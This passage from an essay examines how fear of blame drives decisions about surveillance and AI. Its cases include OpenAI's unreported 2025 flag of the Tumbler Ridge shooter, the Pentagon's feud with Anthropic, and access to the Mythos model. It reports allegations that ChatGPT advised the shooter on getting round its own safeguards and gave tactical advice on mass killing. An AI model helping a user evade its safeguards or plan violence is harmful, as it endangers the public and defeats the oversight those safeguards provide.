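Tiberiu Dragu's *Is There a Trade-off between Security and Liberty?* (2011) applies to secret programmes too. In its model, an agency and a terrorist group each decide how much effort to make. The agency wants weaker privacy protections because they make its work easier. But weaker protections can also change how hard each side tries, so the chance of an attack may stay the same or rise.

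An invented example shows how this can happen even if the terrorists do nothing differently. Suppose an attack would do the agency 100 units of harm and working hard does it 10. The agency chooses whatever gives it the lowest total expected harm.

| | Chance of an attack | Expected cost of an attack to the agency | Cost of effort | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old powers, little effort | 30% | 30 | 0 | 30 |
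| Old powers, hard work | 10% | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| New powers, little effort | 12% | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| New powers, hard work | 6% | 6 | 10 | 16 |

With its old powers the agency works hard, and the chance of an attack is 10%. With the new powers it does better by working less hard, which cuts its own losses from 20 units to 12, but the public gives up some privacy and the chance of an attack rises to 12%. With different numbers, the new powers would make the public safer. For example, if the agency lost 200 units from an attack instead of 100, it would keep working hard and the chance would fall to 6%, so more blame for a missed attack would improve the result.

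Dragu's model shows that an agency can want a power for reasons other than fear of blame or a belief that the public needs it, though neither model shows that a particular programme is wasteful. Congress would therefore learn more about Section 702 from a case-by-case review, like PCLOB's review of the phone records, than from the agencies' wish to keep it.

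## OpenAI and the Tumbler Ridge shooting: a warning not passed to police

AI companies also look for signs of danger in what people type to their chatbots. In June 2025, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, flagged a Canadian user who had been describing gun violence. It closed her account but did not tell the police. Eight months later she killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. Much of the blame OpenAI has since received is for not passing on a warning it already had.

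### From the flag to the lawsuits

OpenAI's software scans conversations for signs of violence, and staff check what it flags. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI gives us a glimpse of how it monitors for misuse*, the company's 2025 rule let reviewers report a user to the police if they thought the person was an imminent threat to others. The account flagged in June 2025 belonged to Jesse Van Rootselaar. About a dozen employees reviewed it and some wanted to call the Canadian police, but the company's leaders decided against it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI knew. It chose not to call the police* (2026), which draws on Wall Street Journal reporting. OpenAI banned the account, and Van Rootselaar opened another.

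On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar, then 18, killed her mother and half-brother at home. She then killed five pupils and an education assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. Later that month, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) and other reports made the ban public. The Canadian government summoned OpenAI's executives to Ottawa. The justice minister said the government would regulate AI companies if OpenAI did not make changes, as the law professor Michael Geist recounts in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*.

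O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, replied on 26 February in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, that in June 2025 "we did not identify credible and imminent planning". She added that OpenAI had since loosened its criteria and would report the account if it discovered it today. In April, chief executive Sam Altman told the town he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement". British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology necessary but "grossly insufficient".

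Seven families sued OpenAI and Altman for negligence (The Verge, *Tumbler Ridge families are suing OpenAI*, 2026). Another 30 lawsuits, from plaintiffs including school staff and students, followed in September (Chiang, *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting*, 2026). Eby said the company had caused the new suits by walking away from mediation (The Canadian Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026).

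British Columbia filed its own suit in San Francisco on 21 September. The province alleges that OpenAI's leaders rejected their reviewers' advice to call the police, and that the company misrepresented ChatGPT as safe. OpenAI had already asked the court to dismiss dozens of earlier claims, arguing that they should be heard in British Columbia.

On 3 December, federal judge Jacqueline Scott Corley rejected OpenAI's request to keep all of the shooter's conversations sealed. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that she ordered their release on 8 December, except for passages about weapons and explosives. No court has yet ruled on whether OpenAI was negligent.

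| Claim | Support as of 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Software flagged the account in June 2025, and staff considered telling the police | OpenAI confirms it |
| OpenAI banned the account, did not tell the police, and found her second account only after the shooting | OpenAI confirms it |
| Some staff recommended telling the police, and leaders overruled them | The Wall Street Journal reported it, and British Columbia alleges it |
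| ChatGPT gave her tactical advice about mass killing | The magazine Mother Jones reported it without identifying its sources |
| A call to the police could have prevented the shooting | British Columbia alleges it |

The province's suit adds little independent support for the claim that leaders overruled their staff. The province bases that claim on the whistleblowers who spoke to the Journal, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026), a summary of a Guardian report.

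### What OpenAI knew in June 2025

The shooter had two accounts, and OpenAI's reviewers in June 2025 could have seen only the first. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI closed that account after she asked about mass killings at a famous shopping mall. One of the magazine's more disturbing claims is that ChatGPT advised her on the second account how to get round its safeguards (The Canadian Press, *‘Horrifying’: Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats*, 2026). O'Leary wrote that OpenAI discovered the second account only after the shooter's name became public. Anyone who reads the conversations from both accounts together will credit the reviewers with knowledge they did not have, a mistake Madarász calls information projection.

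Other warning signs were outside ChatGPT. She had made a Roblox game that simulated a mass shooting at a mall and had posted about guns on Reddit, according to TechCrunch's article *OpenAI debated calling police about suspected Canadian shooter's chats*. Local police had been to her home after she started a fire while on drugs. No public evidence shows that OpenAI's reviewers knew any of this.

Hindsight cannot explain all of the criticism, though. If the Journal is right, some employees saw "an imminent risk of serious harm to others" before anyone had died, and their advice to report the user is better evidence against the company than the shooting itself. That evidence would be easier to judge if OpenAI disclosed how often staff gave such advice. If they recommended reporting 500 users that year and managers refused 400 times, one refusal was likely to look terrible eventually. Overruling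 them would be much harder to defend if they had recommended reporting only five.

The dispute also depends on the word "imminent". The attack came eight months later, so the managers were arguably right that nothing was about to happen. But if the rule was meant to find people who might kill, it was a bad rule, because it failed even when applied correctly.

Nobody knows whether a report would have saved anyone. The province states in its filing that "One telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy" (quoted in Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). The RCMP is Canada's national police force. Officers who knew about the fire might have taken the violent chats more seriously than OpenAI did, because the fire and the chats were more worrying together than separately, but they might also have visited the shooter, found no crime and left.

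### How much of the blame comes from owning the detector

Like the hospital's unused program, a system that scans users' conversations probably makes its owner easier to blame. If the shooter had used a rival service that never scanned conversations, its staff would not have flagged the user, debated what to do or decided against telling police.

British Columbia relies on that decision in its case. The attorney general, Niki Sharma, told reporters that the conversation was "so alarming that it triggered an internal review by OpenAI employees". She cited the review, which was a precaution, as proof of how much the company knew. As with the stored flag in the police example, the record of a warning became evidence against the organization that held it. OpenAI also faces criticism for failing to spot the second account, a criticism that would not have arisen if it had never banned the first.

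Other complaints would remain even if OpenAI had never had a detector. The province argues that ChatGPT had a history of validating users in crisis and producing prohibited content. Judge Corley said a central issue in the lawsuits was how the chatbot responded to someone who "identified herself as a minor struggling with mental health issues". This is blame for use, because it concerns harm the product may have helped cause. If the released conversations show that ChatGPT encouraged her, many people would condemn OpenAI whether or not it had flagged her. We therefore can't tell from the anger at OpenAI how much people blame it for the unused warning alone.

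Several other institutions may have had chances to intervene. In its motions, OpenAI mentions local police, mental-health treatment, gun regulation and schools. OpenAI benefits from pointing to them, but the province, which is responsible for schools and much of the health care, also benefits if attention stays on a company in California. Eby was campaigning for re-election in September when he said that criminal charges should follow if the Mother Jones report was accurate. The province's politicians are also judged by others, but this doesn't make the province's claims false.

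### Whether blame lowered the threshold

OpenAI's change was narrower than much of the coverage implied, because it lowered the evidence needed to report a user but barely changed the wording of the test. The company had looked for credible and imminent planning. Under the revised criteria, it can report a user who has not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack, and mental-health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published on 28 April, still described the test as "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

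OpenAI appears to have had doubts about its old criteria before the shooting. O'Leary wrote 16 days after the shooting that the company had begun working with experts on the criteria "several months ago", which would put the start of that work before the shooting. She did not say when the new criteria took effect. She was writing to ministers who had threatened to regulate her company, so she had good reason to present the change as already under way.

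Even work that began before the shooting may have been a response to blame. OpenAI had publicly explained its 2025 rule amid reports of violence linked to ChatGPT, including a murder-suicide in Connecticut. If the looser criteria were in force before 10 February, OpenAI could also have applied them to accounts it had already banned. O'Leary did not say whether it had done so.

The promises in her letter are more clearly a response to pressure from Canada. At the ministers' request, OpenAI agreed to set up direct contacts with Canadian police. It also promised to get better at catching banned users who return and to periodically review the thresholds in its detection software.

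It is likely that OpenAI had already begun to revise a rule it thought too strict, and that the shooting made it go further and explain itself in public. Dated drafts of the criteria would show how much of the change was already under way and how much the shooting prompted. No public evidence suggests that the change was a defensive decision, which would require OpenAI's managers to believe that reporting more users does more harm than good. Blame may have improved the rule, but it could still push the threshold for reporting too low, as Tetlock and Mellers expect of intelligence agencies after they miss a threat. That could last until a wrongful report causes another scandal.

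### The missing count of referrals

Comparing the number of reports to the police before and after the change would help to show its effect. OpenAI appears not to have published those numbers, or how many reports proved useful.

OpenAI does publish government requests for user data, in which the police ask it about a user. These are easy to confuse with referrals, in which OpenAI tells the police about a user they may never have heard of.

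| Requests received | July to December 2025 | January to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Account details, such as names and payments | 224 | 620 |
| Content, such as conversations | 75 | 146 |
| Emergencies | 10 | 28 |

The 2025 figures come from a half-yearly report by OpenAI and the 2026 figures from OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page. Police who receive a referral may ask for more data, so extra referrals could explain some of the increase. The increase could equally reflect more users, or more detectives learning that chat records exist. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data in response to one of the ten emergency requests.

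OpenAI counted 126,597 reports that it made to the American clearing house for child sexual exploitation in the first half of 2026. A similar count for violence would help, but it would not show whether the looser criteria were worthwhile.

For example, suppose OpenAI's staff review 10,000 users for violent talk in a year, and ten of those users will go on to attack someone. Under strict criteria, the company reports 500 users to the police, including three future attackers. Under looser criteria, it reports 3,000, including six. The share of reports that concern a future attacker falls from about one in 167 to one in 500. But the 2,500 extra reports include only three more attackers, or about one in 833. Whether the extra reports are worth making depends on how many attacks the police could then prevent, and on what happens to the other 2,497 people.

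### The arguments for and against reporting more users

Banning a dangerous user does little to protect anyone else. Van Rootselaar opened a second account, and OpenAI lost track of her. A chatbot company cannot visit a home, talk to a family or check for guns. Police can do some of these things, and they may already know the person. If a report takes a few hours of police time and has even a small chance of preventing several deaths, it may be worth making even though it will probably be wrong. *Closing the Reporting Gap* (Van Dort, 2026) proposes a legal framework for reporting serious online threats, which would take some of these decisions away from individual companies.

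Geist thinks lower thresholds would be a mistake. He warns that users could face police investigations "or worse" over what they type in private, and that companies would have a reason to watch them more closely. The argument for reporting would also apply to emails, text messages and documents stored online. He accepts that, in hindsight, a report would have been better than a ban alone, but he would judge OpenAI by whether it had a sound process and followed it. He wants companies to publish their standards and the number of reports they make, with uniform rules if the government finds those standards too strict.

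Whether his worry about surveillance is justified depends on what the law punishes. Companies would scan more if they were liable for failing to look for threats, but if they were liable only for ignoring threats they had found, they could protect themselves by scanning less. American law requires online companies to report child sexual abuse material they know about but does not require them to search for it, and many search anyway. Violent talk is harder to judge, because the same words may come from a novelist, an angry teenager or someone planning a murder.

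Mistakes are also harder to undo once the police are involved. The AI company Anthropic received about 398,000 appeals against account bans in the first half of 2026 and reversed 42,000, roughly one in ten, according to its *System Trust and Reporting*. Those bans covered every kind of violation, so the figure doesn't show how often bans for violence are mistaken. But a banned user knows about the ban and can appeal it, while someone reported to the police may not find out until officers arrive.

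British Columbia's privacy commissioner is investigating OpenAI, but the public dispute so far is about access to evidence. The company has gone to court to challenge an order to produce documents, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). OpenAI also cited the province's privacy law when it tried to keep the conversations sealed. Judge Corley called that a "vague reference" and noted that nobody in British Columbia had asserted a privacy interest.

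### The therapist's duty to protect

Therapists have faced a similar choice since the 1970s. In 1969, a student at the University of California, Berkeley, told a psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman, easily identifiable as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist told the campus police, who questioned the student, thought he was rational and let him go. According to her parents' lawsuit, the psychologist's superior then ordered staff to destroy the therapy notes and take no further steps to confine him. Nobody had warned Tarasoff or her parents when the student killed her two months later.

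In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect a person whom their patient seriously endangers. The duty applies if the therapist recognises the danger, or should have recognised it by the standards of the profession. Depending on the case, a therapist might have to warn the victim, call the police or take other steps. The court accepted that therapists would sometimes give unnecessary warnings, and thought the lives saved would justify them.

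At OpenAI, too, employees reportedly wanted to act and their superiors stopped them. But the therapist's duty rests on a professional relationship with the patient, and it is unclear whether a court would find a comparable relationship between a chatbot company and one of its hundreds of millions of users. Tarasoff was also identifiable as the intended victim, and in 1985 California limited therapists' liability to cases where a patient had communicated a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim. No public account of the June 2025 conversations mentions such a person, so a therapist who had heard the same things might not have been liable for staying silent. The Tarasoff case also weakens the claim about one telephone call, because the police received a call in 1969 and Tarasoff still died.

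Justice William Clark, who dissented, expected the duty to cause more violence because patients would avoid treatment or hide dangerous thoughts. The economist Griffin Edwards tested this prediction in *Doing Their Duty* (2014) by comparing American states that adopted such laws at different times. He estimated that a mandatory duty to warn raised homicides by 5%. One study can't settle the question, since other changes in those states may have affected homicides, but it gives reason to doubt that more warnings necessarily reduce deaths.

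People may likewise stop telling a chatbot about violent thoughts if they fear a visit from the police. That would matter less than if they stopped confiding in a therapist, because a chatbot can suggest professional help but cannot provide it. If the claims about ChatGPT's advice to Van Rootselaar are true, driving some users away could even make people safer.

### Rules beyond OpenAI

In coverage of the shooting, OpenAI is the only AI company reported to have changed its rules. Anthropic publishes totals for bans and child-safety reports, but neither company publishes how many users it reports to the police for threatening violence. A company that wanted to copy OpenAI's looser criteria could not tell from published figures whether they work.

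When Altman apologised in April, Canada had no law requiring AI companies to report threats, and the federal government had not introduced one. The Next Web noted that the government's bill on police access to online data did not specifically require such reports either. In September, Sharma asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code to make AI companies accountable for what their systems do. That would address the advice ChatGPT allegedly gave, which is separate from a duty to report users.

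OpenAI can reverse its own changes at any time. British Columbia has asked the court in San Francisco to order changes to how the company handles conversations that could lead to violence. If the province wins, those changes will be binding on OpenAI, while its competitors can still set their own thresholds.

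## Deciding whether to deploy or restrict advanced AI

OpenAI held back one warning about one user. Governments and AI companies also have to decide whether to hold back whole systems, and some people who want those systems in use argue from the prospect of blame. Suppose a company has a model that finds flaws in software and has not released it, because criminals could use it too. Somebody who wants it released might argue like this:

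1. The model could find flaws in hospital software before criminals use them to shut a hospital down.
2. While the company holds the model back, such an attack remains possible.
3. If an attack happens, people will blame the company for holding the model back.
4. So the company should release it.

### Where the argument fails

It is usually easy to show that a model "could" prevent an attack, because the word is accurate whether the chance is one in two or one in a million. Deciding whether to deploy the model requires estimates of how likely the attack is and how likely the model is to stop it.

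Hospitals could be attacked whether or not the company releases the model. The decision should depend on how much a release would lower the chance of an attack, and whether a more limited measure would lower it as much. For example, the company could run the model on hospital software itself and send the hospitals the fixes. A release might even make an attack more likely, if criminals benefit more from the model than hospitals do.

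The prediction about blame may well be right, since the company owns the model and would find it hard to plead ignorance. But the argument omits that people would also blame the company if it released the model and criminals used it to shut down a hospital.

Even if all three statements are true, the conclusion does not follow, because none of them addresses the harm a release could do. The prediction about blame makes this omission easy to miss. Fair reviewers will blame the company only if holding back was a mistake, and someone still has to show that it was by weighing the harms and benefits. If the reviewers are biased, they may blame the company even if it was right to hold back. The risk of unfair blame gives managers a reason to protect themselves, but it is not evidence that a release would make hospitals safer.

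An institution can check whether fear of blame has replaced a judgment about benefit by restating its argument without the blame. For example, "How would we explain to the families that we had this and didn't use it?" becomes "This would probably have saved their relatives, and the benefit would have outweighed the drawbacks." People can check the second claim. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board did this for the NSA's phone records when it asked what they had contributed to each case, instead of how officials would explain another attack.

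### The Pentagon's preference for speed

In a memo setting out the AI strategy of the Department of War (the Pentagon), Secretary Pete Hegseth told senior leaders on 9 January 2026 to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment" (Department of War, 2026). *Alignment* means getting AI systems to do what people intend.

That is a claim about benefit, and it may be true. An army that adopts useful AI years after its enemy could lose soldiers needlessly. But Hegseth estimated neither risk, and both vary by system. A program that drafts supply orders may be worth using despite known faults, while one that picks targets may not be.

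Hegseth's orders give his officials reason to fear withholding data or neglecting AI, though he did not mention blame. Anyone who denies a data request from the department's AI office must justify the denial to an under secretary within seven days. Military exercises that don't make meaningful use of AI face a funding review. The AI office ranks projects by speed and impact, and a "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly can waive any requirement that isn't in statute. Hegseth listed testing and certification among the areas where he wanted obstacles removed. He did not ask for a comparable count of errors or accidents, at least in the unclassified memo.

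In the worked model, orders like these raise *m*, the decision-maker's share of blame for leaving a tool unused, but don't change *u*, their share of blame for harm the tool causes. They give a colonel who thinks a program isn't ready a career reason to use it anyway. Using it for that reason would be defensive even if Hegseth sincerely believes in speed.

The orders could also correct past underuse of AI. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, has emphasised that the department historically used too little of it. If officials had been leaving good tools unused because they feared blame for using them, some pressure to use them would help. The department could check whether this pressure helps by recording the tools' mistakes as carefully as it records how fast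 they arrive.

### A missile attack that never happened

Hegseth also ordered that contracts for AI services must allow "any lawful use". The department was already demanding this of Anthropic. American defence and intelligence agencies had used the company's language model, Claude, since 2024. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but refused to drop the two that barred lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

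In early December 2025, Michael asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the company would refuse to help because of its rule on autonomous weapons if hypersonic missiles were flying towards the United States and its models could stop them. Albergotti (2026) reported in *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*, citing people familiar with the administration, that Amodei told the Pentagon to check with Anthropic during such an attack. An Anthropic spokesman called this "patently false" and said that every draft of the contract would have allowed missile defence.

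The official accounts also differ from each other. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic* (2026), reprinted from The Washington Post, a defence official described an intercontinental missile and a January meeting. Michael later stated in a court declaration that the meeting was on 4 December, and that Anthropic's leaders had said the department would have to call in real time for an exception to one of the company's limits.

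Whatever Amodei answered, the hypothetical case assumes that Claude works, that nothing else would, and that only minutes are left. A real decision would have to settle those points, but once they are assumed, anyone who hesitates looks indefensible. In reality, the United States already had missile interceptors that did not depend on Claude, and Anthropic said it would permit missile defence anyway.

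The case also leaves out false alarms. In 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft over Iraq. Amodei (2026) argued in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that today's AI systems are "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons" and would put troops and civilians at risk. He wrote that Anthropic had offered to work with the department to make them more reliable, and that the department had not accepted. Testing his claim would require comparing how often such a weapon hits the wrong target with and without a person in charge. A missile attack has no bearing on his objection to mass surveillance, which was about liberty and gaps in the law.

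Officials had a better argument. One told Albergotti, "You can't lead tactical ops by exception". Nobody can list every emergency in advance, so a contract that allows only foreseen exceptions may fail in an emergency nobody foresaw. Officials would have reason to worry about the limits even if no reviewer ever learned of them.

### Accusations in advance

On 26 February 2026, the Pentagon's chief spokesman said Anthropic could be endangering soldiers. The next day, after the company refused the department's terms, President Trump wrote that its "selfishness" was putting American lives at risk. Hegseth accused it of placing "Silicon Valley ideology above American lives". In these statements, none of the three cited an operation that had failed because of Anthropic's limits on Claude, and Amodei wrote that he knew of no case in which the limits had delayed the military's use of it. Like the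 London police chief's warning about new laws on face recognition, the accusations would make it easier to assign blame later if something failed.

Anthropic did not give in. Hegseth then ordered the Pentagon to stop using Claude within six months, although he had told Anthropic's leaders that it had "exquisite capabilities". Fear of blame for not using Claude does not explain this order. An official driven mainly by that fear would have kept Claude and accepted the limits on its use. Hegseth could expect rival models to fill the gap, as he had told Anthropic's leaders, but switching would still take time and money.

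The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic fits a wish for control better than fear of blame. In *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’* (Ma, 2026), Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, recalled defence leaders realising how much they depended on Anthropic and what losing access could mean. In SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*, he described Anthropic's limits as an irrational obstacle to giving armed drones and other machines more autonomy. Thayer (2026) defended the department in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, arguing that a military cannot plan properly if its supplier reserves control over lawful uses. Politics may have mattered too. Anthropic had opposed the administration on state AI laws and on selling chips to China, and Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, who studies AI in war, told the Post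 that the dispute was as much political as military.

### How two courts judged the Pentagon's reasons

Hegseth had also labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", using laws that let the department exclude suppliers whose products might endanger its systems. Anthropic sued in two courts because he had relied on two different laws.

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California compared officials' stated fears with their actions in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (27 August 2026). Michael had written that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation, but Anthropic showed, without contradiction, that it could not reach or change a model once the department had it. Days before the ban, Hegseth had threatened to use a law that would treat the company as essential to national security. On 4 March, the day after he signed the formal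 designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract, writing, "I think we are very close here". By April, officials were discussing with Anthropic how to use its newest model. Lin concluded that officials had wanted to punish a critic, and ruled that this was unlawful retaliation.

In the case about the other law, the federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on 25 September, by two votes to one. It found "ample support" for the label, according to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026). *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (CCIA, 2026), a critical analysis from a technology trade group, says the majority held that a supplier can be a risk because of "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". Judge Karen Henderson dissented, reading the law as aimed at deliberate and deceptive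 subversion.

The appeals court had already refused to suspend the label in April. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the court weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the military's supply of AI during a war. Federal judges serve for life and courts routinely defer to the government on security, so there is little need to explain the court's caution by fear of blame for a military setback, though that fear could have contributed.

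On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree. The judges are deciding what the secretary may lawfully do, and neither ruling establishes whether Anthropic's limits make anybody safer.

### Executives who fear spending too little

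Some company leaders make a financial argument that resembles the argument from blame. In July 2024, Sundar Pichai, the head of Google's parent company, Alphabet, told investors that investing too little in AI was dramatically riskier than investing too much. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, said in September 2025 that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that he saw a higher risk in moving too slowly.

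Investors also review executives' decisions. A chief executive who misses a boom that every competitor joined will have to explain that to investors on their own, while one who overspends alongside competitors can blame the market. In Scharfstein and Stein's model of herd behaviour, managers in this position copy each other.

But the pursuit of profit could also explain these statements. Pichai said that data centres last a long time and that Alphabet could put spare ones to other uses, so overspending would cost it less than it seemed. If he was right, investing heavily made sense even without fear of blame. Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, so shareholders cannot dismiss him, whereas Pichai answers to founders who control most of the votes at Alphabet. That both men reached the same conclusion suggests that fear of dismissal was not the main reason. Zuckerberg's voting control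 does not protect his reputation, though, and he may still fear being remembered as the man who missed AI.

Neither man was weighing harm to the public. "Under-investing is the greater risk" refers to a risk to the company, so repeating it as a reason for society to build AI faster is misleading. A company can lose a great deal by being second to release a product, even if people could have bought that product from its rival.

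### The banks that could not use Mythos

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model very good at finding flaws in software. Through Project Glasswing, it limited access to organisations doing defensive security work, roughly as the company in the opening example did. Reuters' *Anthropic plans to provide Mythos access to European banks soon* (2026) reported that the first users were the project's partners and about 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. JPMorgan Chase was the only bank that Anthropic had publicly named.

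Other banks worried about being left out. The US Federal Reserve's vice chair said that "banks of all sizes have expressed concern about access" (GARP, 2026). Officials in Brussels looked for a way to let European banks test their systems with the model. According to Banking Exchange, they feared that American firms would learn about weaknesses first and leave European ones exposed. The law firm CMS's *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models* notes that the EU had largely been left out of discussions about Mythos.

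Payment Expert (2026) reports that the US government intervened in the decision after weeks of talks between Anthropic and European banks, because it feared that the model would fall into the wrong hands or spread too widely abroad. If criminals had then broken into a European bank, Anthropic could have pointed to the government's intervention, the government could have cited the risk of the model being stolen, and the bank could have shown that it had asked for access.

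The bank's complaint would have been strong only if access would have prevented the break-in and wider access was worth the danger. Many banks run the same software, so a bank without Mythos still benefits when someone else uses Mythos to find a flaw and the supplier fixes it. Payment Expert also expected the first users to share their findings with the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally. But nobody else will look for flaws in a bank's own private software.

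Whether a bank should have access to an advanced AI model can depend on the chance of theft, as some invented figures show. Suppose access would cut the bank's yearly chance of a serious break-in from 2% to 1%, and a break-in costs $200 million. Access is then worth $2 million a year. Suppose each new user also adds a yearly chance of one in 100,000 that criminals steal the model, at a cost to everybody of $100 billion. Adding the bank then has an expected cost of $1 million a year, so it should have access. If the added chance of theft is one in 10,000, the expected cost is $10 million a year and the bank should wait. A bank that suffered a break-in while waiting would have a much better complaint in the first case, but newspapers could report both cases the same way.

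In June, Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that the EU's cybersecurity agency would get access to the model, and Anthropic has also announced an extension to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. Complaints may have hastened this, but a careful company would also widen access gradually if the early trials went well, and new users may become paying customers. Knowing whom Anthropic admitted first would help show its motive, because a company worried about blame would favour those who complained loudest, while one worried about break-ins would favour those with the weakest defences and the most to lose.

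### Losing to China, and bills to block models

Opponents of restriction in Congress most often warn about losing to China. Senator Ted Cruz opened a hearing in May 2025 by arguing that the United States should beat China by out-innovating it rather than burdening developers with European-style rules. The argument about China is that American AI could keep China from dominating the technology, that rules would slow American AI down, and that voters would not forgive whoever let China win. It has the same form as the argument about hospital software.

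How much a rule would slow American AI companies depends on what it requires. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposed a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. If Chinese developers were nine months behind and never waited, one 90-day wait would use up about a third of the American lead, and three would use up all of it unless the Americans gained ground in between. The worry about China is therefore a serious objection to repeated delays, a weaker one to a single delay, and a much weaker one to a rule that only requires outside testing while other work continues.

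Legislators who cite China when they oppose AI safety rules may fear blame, believe what they say, or want to help companies in their states. Their votes on limiting AI chip exports offer some evidence of their motives, because those limits would slow China without directly slowing American developers. A legislator who also opposes the limits is probably moved by something else, such as chipmakers' revenue, or by a belief that the limits don't work.

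Members of Congress have also sought to restrict advanced AI. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals, none of which had become law by 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would go further by requiring approval before a company releases an advanced model.

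The power to block a model would also be a capability that the government could be blamed for not using. If a model that the regulator could have stopped later helped to cause a disaster, investigators would find the regulator's file on it and ask why the regulator did nothing. Nobody would hold an inquiry if blocking a model delayed the discovery of a useful medicine by two years. If each release required approval, an official would have to sign for it, much like a judge who releases a defendant. Fear of blame could then lead the regulator to block too many models, even while it pushes the army to deploy too much AI.

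Some of the push for restriction comes from the developers. More than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter asking the US government to back international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Amodei called for a slowdown in September, with support from the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, though he opposes a general pause.

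Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to shape rules to favour one's own company. He may be right, since large companies can afford compliance more easily than small ones. Another possible motive is to share blame. A developer whose model passed a government test can share responsibility for what the model does, as Kentucky's judges could once the law recommended release. A developer sincerely worried about the danger would also want a law, because a company that slows down alone loses customers to rivals that don't. Each motive would lead a company to favour different rules. A company seeking protection from competitors would want costly rules for everybody, one seeking to share blame would want government approval to limit its liability, and one worried about the danger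 would accept strict liability and tests that it might fail.

### Disasters that leave nobody to assign blame

An institution can be blamed for a disaster only if people survive it and can trace its cause. After a missile strike, a bank hack or a lost war, many people remain to ask who held back a useful AI system. If an AI system caused human extinction, no one would be left to hold an inquiry. Fear of blame therefore does little to make anyone careful about that possibility, which some people who build these systems take seriously.

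In the version of the worked model where the tool prevents an expected harm of 6 at a cost of 5, society gains 1 from its use. By using it, the decision-maker avoids 4.6 in expected blame and bears 0.5 of the cost. Suppose using the tool also carries a one in 100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe of size 1,000,000. This adds an expected harm of 10, so using the tool now leaves society 9 worse off. Whether the decision-maker still uses it depends on what would happen to her after a catastrophe.

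| After the catastrophe | Her expected loss from it | What she does |
|---|---|---|
| People survive, and she bears half of the harm | 5.0 | Leaves the tool off |
| People survive, but she can lose no more than 500 | 0.005 | Uses it |
| Nobody survives | 0 | Uses it |

If the official had left the tool off, she would lose 500 after an ordinary harm of 1,000. That is also the most she can lose through blame, because she has only one job and one reputation, however many people die. Fear of blame therefore weakens relative to the harm well before a disaster kills everybody. She would also die in an extinction, and she may fear that a great deal, but her own death is a tiny part of the total loss.

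In *The tragedy of the uncommons*, the legal scholar Jonathan Wiener (2016) gives three broader reasons why societies neglect such dangers. People have no memory of a comparable event, their concern does not grow in proportion to the number of deaths, and the law cannot deter people if nobody will be able to punish them. CSER's summary of his lecture, also titled *The Tragedy of the Uncommons*, contrasts these dangers with ordinary shared problems such as overfishing, where societies can learn from experience and organise a response. Wiener thinks the impossibility of learning from an extinction is a better argument for acting early than uncertainty is.

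He also warns that precautions against one catastrophe can make another more likely. Restricting AI might mean losing a tool that would have stopped a deadly pandemic, and if that pandemic killed everyone, nobody would be left to blame the institution for that choice either. Fear of blame still favors deployment, because most of the harms people expect AI to prevent, such as illness and cyberattacks, would leave survivors, while the worst harm it might cause would not.

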